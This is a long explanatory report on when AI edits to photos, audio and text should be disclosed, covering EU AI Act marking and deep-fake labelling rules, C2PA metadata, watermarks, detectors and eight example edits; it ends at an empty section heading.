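# When an AI edit counts as deceptive: labelling laws, provenance records and detectors

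## What counts as an edit, and four ways to judge one

AI editing means using a machine-learning tool to change an existing photograph, recording or text. AI generation means having a model make the whole thing from a prompt, although the two overlap. Phone cameras, photo editors, call software and word processors now include AI editing tools, some of which run without the user noticing. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union, China, India and California have written rules meant to tell the public when AI made or changed what they see and hear, and large social platforms add their own labels. All of these rules need a threshold, because almost every published photograph has passed through some software and only a few of the changes could mislead anybody.

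Two photographs show the difficulty. In a test for *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*, staff at the photography site PetaPixel used Generative Fill, a tool in Adobe Photoshop, to remove a tiny speck from a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul, then uploaded the result to Instagram. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights lawyer arrested over a protest at a church, that showed her crying as someone with a badge led her away. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the picture had been manipulated, and Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest in response.

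With generative fill, a user can select a speck in a photograph of a tower and have the model paint clean wall over it, or select a person's eyes and mouth and type a request for tears. Most people would presumably say the crying face is the one that needs a label. But Instagram labelled the photograph of the tower "Made with AI", while the White House posted the tears without disclosing the change, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026).

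### The techniques

Retouching is the old name for small corrections to a picture. Photoshop's Clone Stamp copies pixels from one part of a photograph to another, and the Spot Healing Brush also blends them in. Generative fill, which engineers also call inpainting, instead uses a model trained on many other pictures to produce new pixels that suit the surroundings. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used generative fill to make pictures for an experiment. Software traced the exact outline of an object, a fill model painted a replacement inside the outline, and a last step restored every pixel outside it. In one picture, a cat replaced a dog.

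Upscaling raises the resolution of an image. Traditional upscaling computes each new pixel from its neighbours, which makes the picture larger but no sharper. A generative upscaler adds detail such as eyelashes, skin texture or the letters on a sign. This detail is a plausible guess based on the model's training data, so if the original face was a blur, the eyes in the result may not match the person's real eyes.

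Noise reduction takes hiss, hum or traffic out of a recording, or grain out of a picture. Simple filters turn down the frequencies where the noise lies. Newer models predict which part of the sound is speech. Some synthesise the speech again, and can make up a syllable that a passing lorry drowned out.

Voice cloning starts from a sample of someone talking. A model derives a numerical profile of the voice, then generates audio in that voice from any typed text, whether a whole speech or a single replacement word in an existing recording.

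In text, the equivalent of a retouch is a grammar correction, which changes "they was" to "they were" and leaves the rest alone. Paraphrasing changes more, because a language model writes a new passage with roughly the same meaning. The same chatbot does both, depending on the request, and a user who asks it to "polish" a paragraph may well get back new sentences.

### Marks, labels and detectors

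A mark is a machine-readable sign in a file that AI generated or changed it. A label is a notice that a person sees or hears without special tools. A detector is a classifier that estimates from the content itself, with or without a mark, whether AI made or edited it. The three are easy to confuse because one often leads to another. Instagram's label, for instance, appears when Meta's systems find a mark in an uploaded file or when the uploader discloses using AI.

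Most marks are either signed metadata or watermarks, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, explains both. With signed metadata, the editing tool attaches a record of what it did. It also computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes if the file is altered, and seals the record and hash with a cryptographic signature. Checking software later verifies the signature against a list of trusted signers and recomputes the hash. A mismatch means the file has changed since it was signed. Content Credentials, the format of the industry coalition C2PA, work this way. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the record is intact, but Young and colleagues insist that it does not show that the picture is true. Signed metadata is also easy to lose. When PetaPixel's staff copied their edited picture onto a blank document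 and saved it again, Instagram no longer labelled it.

A watermark sits in the content itself. An encoder shifts pixels or sound samples in a pattern too slight for people to notice, and a decoder recovers the pattern, often even after later changes to the file. The pattern usually carries at least an identifying number that leads to a fuller record. The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermarking system initially flagged the White House picture, but later checks with Google's tool gave inconsistent results, so it remains unclear whether the file carried a watermark. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Some companies also keep a database of hashes, called fingerprints, which they compare with files found online. Fingerprinting does not change the file.

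Detectors work without the toolmaker's cooperation, but they return only a probability. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, an MIT policy brief (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), adds that detectors can miss new kinds of AI content, and that false positives and false negatives both erode trust in the labels. Unaided people are no substitute, since in the experiment behind *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers who knew they were judging authorship identified AI-altered posts at a rate close to chance.

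### Four tests

The threshold for labelling matters because a label can make people doubt accurate content; otherwise a platform could label everything. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts built around misleading AI images. In the first of their two experiments, a label reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 of a standard deviation, and one reading "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. Every image in the study was misleading, so lower belief was the intended effect. But the 2023 brief cites experiments in which an AI label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so a photographer who removed a speck could reasonably worry that a label would make people doubt the photo.

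Under a tool-based rule, any use of an AI tool triggers the label, however small the change. Software can apply such a rule by itself, because the editing program can detect which tool ran. Wittenberg and colleagues also think it is easier and less contentious for a platform to establish how a picture was made than whether it is true. But how a picture was made may have nothing to do with what the viewer sees. PetaPixel's staff removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill and the Clone Stamp, and got the same picture each time, with no label. David Rand, one of the MIT researchers, told MIT Sloan that much AI content misleads no one and that a lot of misleading content is made without AI. A tool-based rule can also be abused. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses generative fill to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool signs an accurate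 record that AI modified part of the picture, and any website that displays only "AI-modified" then makes a real event look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where in the picture the edit is.

An amount-based rule depends on how much of the content changed. For text, *MixDetect* (2026) offers an exact measure, S = QM, where Q is the share of words that the AI editing affected, M is the average strength of the change among those words, and S is the overall amount. If a complete replacement counts as 1, an article with light changes (0.1) to 80 per cent of its words scores 0.08, and so does one with heavy changes (0.8) to 10 per cent of them. Because such different edits can get the same score, the MixDetect framework also locates the edits word by word. The more serious limitation is that S does not measure how important a change is. Changing a single "denied" to "admitted"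 in a thousand-word article gives an S of at most 0.001.

Deng's experiment supports the same conclusion for pictures. Fifty-nine people looked at 60 images while a webcam tracked their gaze. Some images were untouched, and others had an AI replacement that was small (5 to 10 per cent of the picture) or large (25 to 40 per cent), and either plausible, such as a cat in place of a dog, or implausible, such as a toaster in place of the dog. People spent about 60 per cent of their viewing time on the large edits and 16 per cent on the small ones, but whether they recognised a picture as fake depended mainly on plausibility. Size had a weak effect, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Webcam tracking is crude and this is a single study, but the finding is awkward for rules based on the amount edited, since a small, believable edit is both easy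 to overlook and hard to recognise.

A meaning-based rule applies when the edit changes what the content says or shows. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, proposes a similar test, whether AI materially changes the content's status as a piece of communication. The EU's exemption of standard editing from its marking duty rests partly on the same idea. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to judge each borderline case, such as Sekwenz's examples of beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps. Editors can judge their own work generously. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed a creator of finance content who used generative fill to fit magazine images to a layout and never disclosed it, considering the change minor. After discussing how people might misuse such edits, the creator was less sure that routine ones should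 be exempt. LeeYouk spoke to only six people at this stage, two of them creators, so the interview illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Under an audience-based rule, the label depends on whether the result would mislead the people likely to see it. An essay in Tech Policy Press favours this approach, arguing that a description of a technical change is of little use to people who want to know whether it matters to them. This rule is the hardest of the four to automate because the answer depends partly on information outside the file.

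A photograph shows a town square with one man walking across it. He takes up 2 per cent of the frame, and an editor removes him with generative fill. A tool-based rule requires a label, though it would not if the editor had used the Clone Stamp. An amount-based rule with a threshold of, say, 5 per cent does not require one. A meaning-based rule probably does, since the picture now shows an empty square. Under an audience-based rule, it depends on where the picture appears. In a family album, the edit misleads nobody about anything that matters to them, and the MIT brief gives the removal of strangers from a family photo as an example of harmless AI editing. In a news report on whether residents are obeying a curfew, the edited picture is false evidence.

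None of these tests refers to the editor's motive, though intent to deceive is what most people object to. One reason is that metadata can record that a tool ran, and when, but not why. People can also redescribe their purpose afterwards. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026), Levy Armstrong's attorney said she had been "calm and composed" during the arrest, and a White House spokesperson responded publicly, "The memes will continue". If the picture was a joke, a rule against intentional deception might not cover it, even if viewers believed it was real.

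Someone who sharpens a blurred face in good faith can still mislead people by publishing the features of a person who was never there. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's AI Act therefore use an objective test, under which content can be a deep fake even if nobody meant to deceive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises research finding that people take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean intentionally misleading, so a label with either word implies that the editor meant to deceive, which the rule does not require.

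### Eight test edits

Eight edits, all of them things that ordinary software can do, cover most of the ground between a harmless correction and a fabrication.

1. Removing a dust spot from a photograph with generative fill. The spot comes from dirt on the lens or sensor and was never part of the scene.
2. Removing a passer-by from the background of a photograph.
3. Slimming a face or body in a picture of a real person.
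4. Sharpening a blurred face with a model that fills in detail the camera did not capture.
5. Removing noise from a voice recording while leaving the speaker's words as they were.
6. Replacing one spoken word in a recording with a clone of the speaker's voice.
7. Correcting the grammar of a text.
8. Rewriting an article paragraph by paragraph with a language model, so that the information stays much the same and most of the sentences are new.

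A strict tool-based rule covers all eight whenever they are done with an AI tool. Judging them by the amount changed gives stranger results. Noise removal alters nearly every sample in a sound file but, if it goes well, none of the words. The cloned word may last half a second, yet it can turn a denial into a confession.

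## The EU's marking rule and its exception for standard editing

The EU's AI Act applies something close to a meaning-based rule to the eight test edits. Article 50(2), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply generative AI tools to mark the tools' output, but makes an exception for standard editing. The Act does not define standard editing. The European Commission tried to define it in its guidelines of 20 July 2026, but these are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

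### Who must mark, and what

The marking duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. This applies even if the tool is free, and it covers companies outside the EU that offer the tool there. When a photographer removes a stranger from a picture with generative fill, the duty therefore falls on the maker of the photo editor, not the photographer. A firm that retrains another company's system and puts it into service under its own brand also becomes a provider. A platform that only hosts the picture is not a provider, although the Commission urges platforms to leave marks in place. People who use AI professionally may have to show the public a visible label under a separate part of Article 50.

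Outputs must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Commission reads this as two obligations, so a provider that marks its output but offers no means of reading the mark breaks the rule. The detection tool has to return a result that a person can understand. Article 50 also says that people must get this information no later than their first exposure to the content. The Commission takes first exposure to mean the moment somebody decides to check a file and opens the detection tool, so this rule does not require a visible notice on the picture. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

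The rule covers images, video, audio and text, including AI material mixed with human work. The Commission excludes source code, messages that only machines read, and short strings such as single words and image captions. In film and game production, only the final version needs a mark. Some internal technical documents are also exempt if safeguards keep them inside the company.

### The two editing exceptions

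A provider need not mark output where its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where the system does not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics, meaning what it says or shows. (A further exception, for systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations, has nothing to do with editing.)

The Commission describes standard editing as "preparing existing content for publication or distribution". It includes small improvements to readability, grammar, quality and format, and excludes generating new content. Editing goes beyond this when it changes the content materially, in ways that affect "its meaning, style or intent". An alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics, and the Commission wants each case judged on factors such as the type of media and, again, any change to meaning, style or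 intent. So the two exceptions come down to nearly the same test. The Commission illustrates them with a single list of exempt edits, and, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out, does not specify which exception covers which example. A list of changes that need a mark follows. The main entries in both are these:

| | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Grammar and spelling correction; minor stylistic polishing; translation; transcripts of conversations | Summaries; paraphrasing or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
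| Pictures and video | Removing dust spots and red-eye; sharpening for clarity; minor cropping and colour correction; colourising black-and-white images; blurring faces; deleting backgrounds; filling in pixels to fit a new frame shape | Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects in a way that changes meaning and substance; replacing a face; altering body shape or skin colour; composite images that change how people or events appear |
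| Sound | Noise reduction that leaves the meaning alone; equalisation; custom synthetic voices that let people with disabilities communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

### Edits that strain the lists

Several exempt edits generate new content. Black-and-white film records brightness but not hue, so a model that colourises an old photograph has to guess whether a coat was green or brown. Filling in pixels to turn an upright picture into a wide one adds scenery that the camera did not capture. Since standard editing is supposed to involve no new content, these edits fit better under the exception for insubstantial alterations, which has no such condition. Even there the fit is sometimes poor. A model must choose a skin colour to colourise a portrait, and altering a person's skin colour requires a mark. Deleting the background is exempt, but it can hide whether the seats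 behind a politician at a podium were full or empty.

Sharpening is the more serious case. The exempt list describes it only as "sharpening for enhanced clarity" and doesn't distinguish tools that strengthen edges already in the picture from those that invent detail, as generative upscalers do. A provider could fairly claim the exemption for a tool that invents clear facial features for a blurred suspect, but a regulator could reply that this is a "substantial facial modification", which needs a mark. None of the Commission's examples resolves this question.

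Translation is exempt from the marking rule, even though it replaces every word of a text and often shifts its tone, for instance when the target language forces a choice between a formal and a familiar "you". Paraphrasing in the original language may not be exempt. One reason to treat them differently is that a translator tries to preserve what the author said, while a paraphrase can disguise where a passage came from. But if a chatbot translates a text from English into French and back again, the result is a paraphrase, even though each step is exempt on its own.

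The wording on paraphrase also appears to conflict with the general test. Rewriting needs a mark if it changes "style, structure and meaning", apparently all three, while under the general test a change to meaning, style *or* intent is enough. A rewrite that keeps every fact but replaces most of the sentences would therefore need a mark under the general test but not under the paraphrase wording.

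Specialists have made mistakes with the lists too. Orrick published a table of the rules less than four weeks after the guidelines came out. One row correctly lists face blurring and black-and-white conversion as exempt, but the next lists both, along with translation, as not exempt. The error doesn't affect the law, but smaller providers may well rely on such summaries.

### How the Code of Practice tells providers to mark

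Under the guidelines, providers choose their own marking technique. A voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 is much more specific. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique yet meets the Act's requirement that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Signatories therefore put two layers of marking on pictures, sound, video and text in files such as PDFs. One layer is an imperceptible watermark. The other is digitally signed, time-stamped metadata, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA's format the only one that qualifies. One layer is enough for AI built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product.

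Loose text, such as a chatbot's reply, has no file to hold metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text watermarks usually work through the choice of words and add no hidden characters. Where several next words would do about equally well, the software uses a secret key to favour some of them. A detection tool with the key then checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. A short passage offers few such choices, so the Code requires a watermark only on text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers and that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

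The length threshold fits poorly with a test based on meaning, because a false 100-word statement from a minister needs no watermark and a single replaced word is outside the rule altogether.

As far as technically feasible, marks must survive compression, screenshots, cropping, voice enhancement, paraphrasing and repeated translation. Signatories must also preserve, where they can, any metadata marks already in a file that a user uploads for editing. Their detection tools must be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. Bontcheva and colleagues say providers may limit access to the tools that read text watermarks to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results can mislead. They left detectors that work without any mark optional because they judged them too immature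 to satisfy the Act.

IPTC notes that anyone checking a picture for a watermark currently has to try each provider's tool in turn. The Code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example by running a shared tool or by adding a readable pointer to the right tool in the content itself. The second draft of the Code required a publicly readable watermark for pictures, sound and video. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version makes it one option among several.

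Signatories must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but do not require them to record the kind of edit, such as the removal of an object. An image with a lamp-post removed can therefore carry the same basic mark as one with a crowd added.

### Why marking everything is tempting

Under point 92 of the guidelines, the marking duty depends on the individual output. If one chatbot both summarises articles and corrects spelling, its provider has to mark the summaries but not the corrected texts.

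To use the exception, the provider has to sort outputs as the system produces them. Software can compare the input with the output, and a request to "fix the commas" is a strong clue that the edit is exempt. But the size of the change is no better a guide here than under an amount-based rule, since a translation changes every word and is exempt. With a photograph, the program would have to recognise whether the user is removing a speck or a person, and then whether the person mattered. That may depend on a caption written later. If a user removes a person walking across a town square, the maker of the photo editor cannot know whether the picture will go in a family album or a report on a curfew. Intent is even harder to judge, because the user may never have stated it.

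A provider can avoid these judgements by marking everything. The exceptions remove the duty to mark but don't forbid marking, whereas leaving out a required mark can lead to a fine. It is also simpler to keep a model's watermark on for every request than to turn it off for some.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have reached this position. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every model it launches in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support marking from the start, and it applies the marks worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges a text may test positive even if the user only had Claude proofread, format or translate human writing. The Commission exempts all three. The mark correctly shows that the model handled the text, but an editor or teacher who reads it as proof that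 AI wrote the piece has a false positive. Claude's watermark can also become undetectable if the text is heavily rewritten, mixed with other text or very short.

The law's test is whether AI changed the meaning of the content, but the resulting marks may indicate only that someone used an AI tool. It is not clear that lawmakers intended this. The Commission defines a reliable marking system partly by its ability to distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content, and a system that marks text because AI corrected its commas does this badly. Detection tools could make up for much of this weakness by showing how much of a text or picture AI changed, and where. The Code allows but does not require this.

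### Dates, fines and signatories

Systems new to the EU market since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the first day. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. Nobody has to mark content made before August.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety rules, handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office takes over where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Anyone can lodge a complaint.

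By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section of the Code, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs were not on the list. Companies outside the Code can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. Authorities can treat a signatory's commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

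No authority appears to have announced an investigation or a fine under Article 50(2) by early December 2026. It would be early for either, because the duty is only days old for tools with the later deadline. In October, Ball estimated that this group included most of the chatbots and image generators people had used over the summer.

### The eight test edits under the marking rule

Removing a dust spot (edit 1) and correcting grammar (edit 7) are both on the exempt list. The spot removal is exempt even though it was done with generative fill, because the entry describes the result and not the tool. Instagram, by contrast, labelled PetaPixel's photograph of the tower because of the tool used.

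Slimming a body (edit 3) needs a mark, and the Commission sets no minimum amount of slimming. Changes to a face need one only if they are "substantial", so slightly narrowing a jaw may not. Replacing a spoken word with a voice clone (edit 6) needs a mark because the new word is realistic speech in a specific person's voice. The exclusion for single words does not apply, because it covers letters and symbols, not sound.

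Removing the passer-by (edit 2) calls for a mark if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture. This test is sensible for an editor who knows where the picture will appear, but nearly unusable for a provider who doesn't.

Noise reduction (edit 5) is exempt as long as the words stay the same. But some noise-reduction models generate the speech anew, and the rule, read literally, requires a mark on that output because it is synthetic speech in a specific person's voice. The exemption is presumably meant to cover ordinary clean-up by any method, but it is harder to justify when the model has added a syllable that the microphone missed.

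The sharpened face (edit 4) is exempt under a literal reading of the entry on sharpening. It probably should not be exempt when the model has invented the features viewers would use to recognise someone, because the edited picture then identifies a person the original did not.

Rewriting an article (edit 8) changes its style throughout, which is enough to require a mark under the general test. But the edit goes paragraph by paragraph, and many paragraphs have fewer than 150 words. If the user submits them one at a time, a provider following the Code could leave each reply without a watermark. The finished article would then have no watermark, although the same rewrite would have needed one if done in a single request.

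## The EU's visible labels for deep fakes and published text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act puts a separate duty on deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally. Since 2 August 2026 they have had to disclose when AI generated or manipulated a deep fake, or a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. Whoever publishes an edited picture can tell where it will appear, while the maker of the photo editor usually cannot.

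The disclosure has to be a label that people can see or hear without a special tool or an extra click. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, such as a watermark, because people can't see it. Fewer things need a label than a mark. The maker of an image generator must mark a picture of a dragon, but a toy company that publishes the picture does not have to label it, since nobody will take it for a photograph of a real animal. The European Commission, whose July guidelines also cover this duty, says the aim is to reduce impersonation, fraud and misinformation and to help people make informed decisions.

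### Who has to label

The deployer is whoever decides to use an AI system and for what purpose. When a newspaper's staff edit pictures with AI, the deployer is the newspaper, not the individual journalists. A company that orders an advertisement but has no say in how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only hosts other people's posts. The labelling duty also covers foreign companies that post deep fakes on the open internet, since they can foresee that Europeans will see them.

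The Act does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drowning in AI Slop* that this may exempt a large share of the social media users who make and spread such content. The exemption's scope is uncertain. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who publicly spread deep fakes on matters of public interest.

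The Digital Services Act is more relevant to personal posts. It requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and lists prominent labelling of deceptive images, sound and video as one optional way to do so. The Act applies whichever editing tool was used, so removing a passer-by with the Clone Stamp is treated the same as removing one with generative fill.

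### What makes something a deep fake

Under the Act, a picture, sound recording or video that AI made or altered is a deep fake if it resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear to somebody to be authentic or truthful. The Commission divides this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

Resemblance has to be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity. The content need not be an exact copy. The deployer compares it with the real thing and considers how many of the real thing's distinctive features it reproduces.

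The Commission reads the word "existing" to include anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could have existed, because realistic inventions can deceive people too. A portrait of a woman whom a model made up can therefore be a deep fake, but an image of a person flying unaided or an elephant driving a car cannot. This reading goes further than the plain wording, which seems to limit the rule to real people and places. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a scholarly dispute on the point that predates the guidelines, and the Court of Justice could still choose the narrower reading.

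The list of subjects excludes very little. Objects include buildings, artworks and consumer goods. Entities are animals and other living things, and events are any realistic scenes.

Most disputes will probably concern the last criterion, false appearance, which content meets if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Content is authentic if it comes from the source or process it seems to come from, and truthful if what it shows is correct. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The results may be correct and the congratulations sincere, but the video falsely appears to be a recording of the executive.

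Content can be a deep fake whether or not the publisher meant to deceive anyone. The deployer has to judge the content as a whole, including its message, where it will appear and what the audience there expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake but is not decisive. By this standard, if AI made the tears in the White House's picture of a crying Nekima Levy Armstrong, calling it a meme would not be a defence, because viewers of an official account had reason to take a realistic picture of a real arrest as a record of what happened.

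The Commission requires deployers to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see the content, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. Content that would fool only these groups may still be a deep fake. An AI video of a celebrity that most twenty-year-olds would recognise as fake may therefore need a label on a platform that older people also use. But a company that publishes a picture only for paying subscribers does not have to account for a subscriber reposting it, even though strangers who see the copy out of context are probably the easiest to mislead.

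What audiences expect can also take content out of the definition. Film audiences expect special effects, so AI backgrounds and routine post-production are unlikely to make a film a deep fake. A younger version of a living actor, a digital replica of a dead one, or an untrue scene in a documentary probably does.

### When an edit is insignificant

Under point 116 of the guidelines, an AI edit that alters only insignificant aspects of existing content may matter so little to people's judgement of the content that the result is not a deep fake. The Commission's examples include removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting, correcting colours, reducing noise and making "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". Whether any of these edits is exempt depends on the context and on how it affects what people believe about the content.

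Extending the background of a jacket advertisement or removing a pedestrian from it probably changes nothing that customers rely on, but the background of a news photograph is often evidence. The Commission warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images, beyond standard technical and editorial practice, may give people a false idea of the picture. The same edit to the same photograph can therefore require a label on a news site but not on a billboard. The Commission does not define standard editorial practice, so news organisations' own codes will presumably help determine which edits need a label.

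In advertising, an AI image of a product needs a label if it could mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look better than it is. A photograph of a real car on an AI-generated background needs no label, provided the advertisement does not mislead people about the car. A generated street behind a small hatchback would mislead few buyers, but a generated river that reaches halfway up its doors suggests that the car can drive through deep water. A label would not make a misleading advertisement lawful, because the rules on misleading advertising apply separately.

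Some advertisers may not know that AI changed their pictures. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Meta enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in an AI personalisation tool without REI's knowledge. The tool altered a supplier's photograph so that it showed a deformed bicycle, and the picture ran on Instagram for about a week. REI confirmed this in June, before the labelling duty applied. If it happened now, it would be hard to say who owed the label, because the duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides to use the system, and REI had not decided to use it.

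### Art and satire

Deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it must not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. The Code of Practice suggests putting it in the credits, on an exhibition leaflet or on an entrance ticket. Other deep fakes normally need a label on the content itself. On a video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deep fake must begin with a short spoken notice.

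The mention of end credits is odd because the Act requires disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to the content, and end credits come after the audience has seen the film.

The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The nature of the work has to be clear to the people who see it, from its style, its setting or their expectations. A picture that puts a politician in a humorous scene to criticise a policy qualifies. A realistic image implying that celebrities did something they never did does not qualify if it has no satirical or fictional purpose, and neither does realistic AI video of the Holocaust on social media. The ordinary labelling rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. Satire that briefly fools people probably won't qualify for the lighter treatment, because at first its audience cannot tell that it is satire.

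### Published text

Deployers must label AI text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest, even if the text is accurate and deceives no one. Text counts as published when a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers can access it, which excludes company intranets and small private chat groups. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples are an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and an AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media page. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

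Under a broad exception, a text needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Review means that somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spellcheck, a review by a second AI system or a quick approval is not enough. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

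Under this exception, an article that a model wrote from start to finish can appear without a label if an editor has checked it properly. Deep fakes have no such exception, so a newspaper must label one however carefully its picture editor examined it. The difference makes some sense, because an editor can check that the statements in an AI-written article are true, but checking a synthetic recording doesn't make it real.

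Unlike the marking rule, this rule covers AI translation. The Commission lists an AI translation of a human-written article among the texts that need no label because a human has reviewed them. A news site that publishes unreviewed machine translations of its own reporting therefore has to label them.

The exception no longer applies if AI changes the text after editorial sign-off. Suppose an editor approves an article saying that a drug "may reduce" the risk of stroke, and the website's AI software then shortens the article for phone screens and changes the phrase to "reduces". Nobody has checked the new claim. Under point 136, the publisher must treat the altered text as AI-generated or manipulated and label it. A second human review would presumably restore the exception. The Commission's wording leaves some doubt about smaller changes, since one sentence covers any AI modification after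 sign-off and the next refers only to "substantive" intervention. An AI correction to a comma probably wouldn't cancel the exception.

Such a change may be difficult to prove. The European Commission's first draft of the Code (2025) required publishers relying on the exception to record the date of each approval and a reference to the approved version, such as a file name. An authority could have compared that version with the published one. Under the final Code, publishers have to describe their review process and name whoever is responsible but, as Freshfields notes, need not record individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. The looser requirements save newsrooms a lot of paperwork but remove the simplest way to find out whether AI changed a text after an editor approved it.

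### The categories that the Code dropped

The first draft also required deployers to sort the content they labelled into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content contained no authentic human material. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI material, with the AI affecting the meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or anything else that might falsely appear authentic. Text counted as AI-assisted only if AI had substantially affected its content. Examples of AI assistance included removing objects, applying beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, and rewriting or summarising a human text. Some were seemingly small edits, such as removing noise so that an interviewee appears to be in a different place.

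The second draft, in March 2026, dropped these categories. The European Commission described the new version as more flexible and less burdensome in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) thought the sorting would have been "a significant ongoing classification burden". The drafters, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made any elements that went beyond the Act voluntary and had left questions of definition to the Commission's guidelines. The Act does not require deployers to disclose how much of the work AI did, so a compulsory division into two categories could be seen as going beyond it.

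*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, from the newsletter aicentral, was harsher, arguing that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the regime. The July guidelines partly address this criticism with criteria and examples that the drafts of the Code lacked. But the final text still leaves the distinction between deep fakes and ordinary editing to case-by-case assessment, as Garina had noted of the draft guidelines.

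The old distinction survives in voluntary form in three free icons, all of which show the letters "AI". One adds "GENERATED" and is for content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). Another adds "MODIFIED" and is for existing human-made content that AI has altered. The third has only the letters, and the deployer can add other wording or a link to more information. Deployers can also design their own label if its main element is the letters "AI". CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains that using an official icon does not by itself prove compliance with the law.

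Some content fits neither of the icons that include a word. If an illustrator generates a picture and then repaints half of it by hand, AI did not make all of it, but there was no earlier human work for AI to modify. "MODIFIED" is also very broad, since it could describe a news photograph with one bystander removed or a video with a different person's face. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to add what exactly AI changed, such as a face, but the Code does not require this. They also state that the label is meant to inform people about the role of AI, not to judge whether the content is trustworthy. Many viewers may still treat it as a judgment of trustworthiness.

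### Google and Meta's objections

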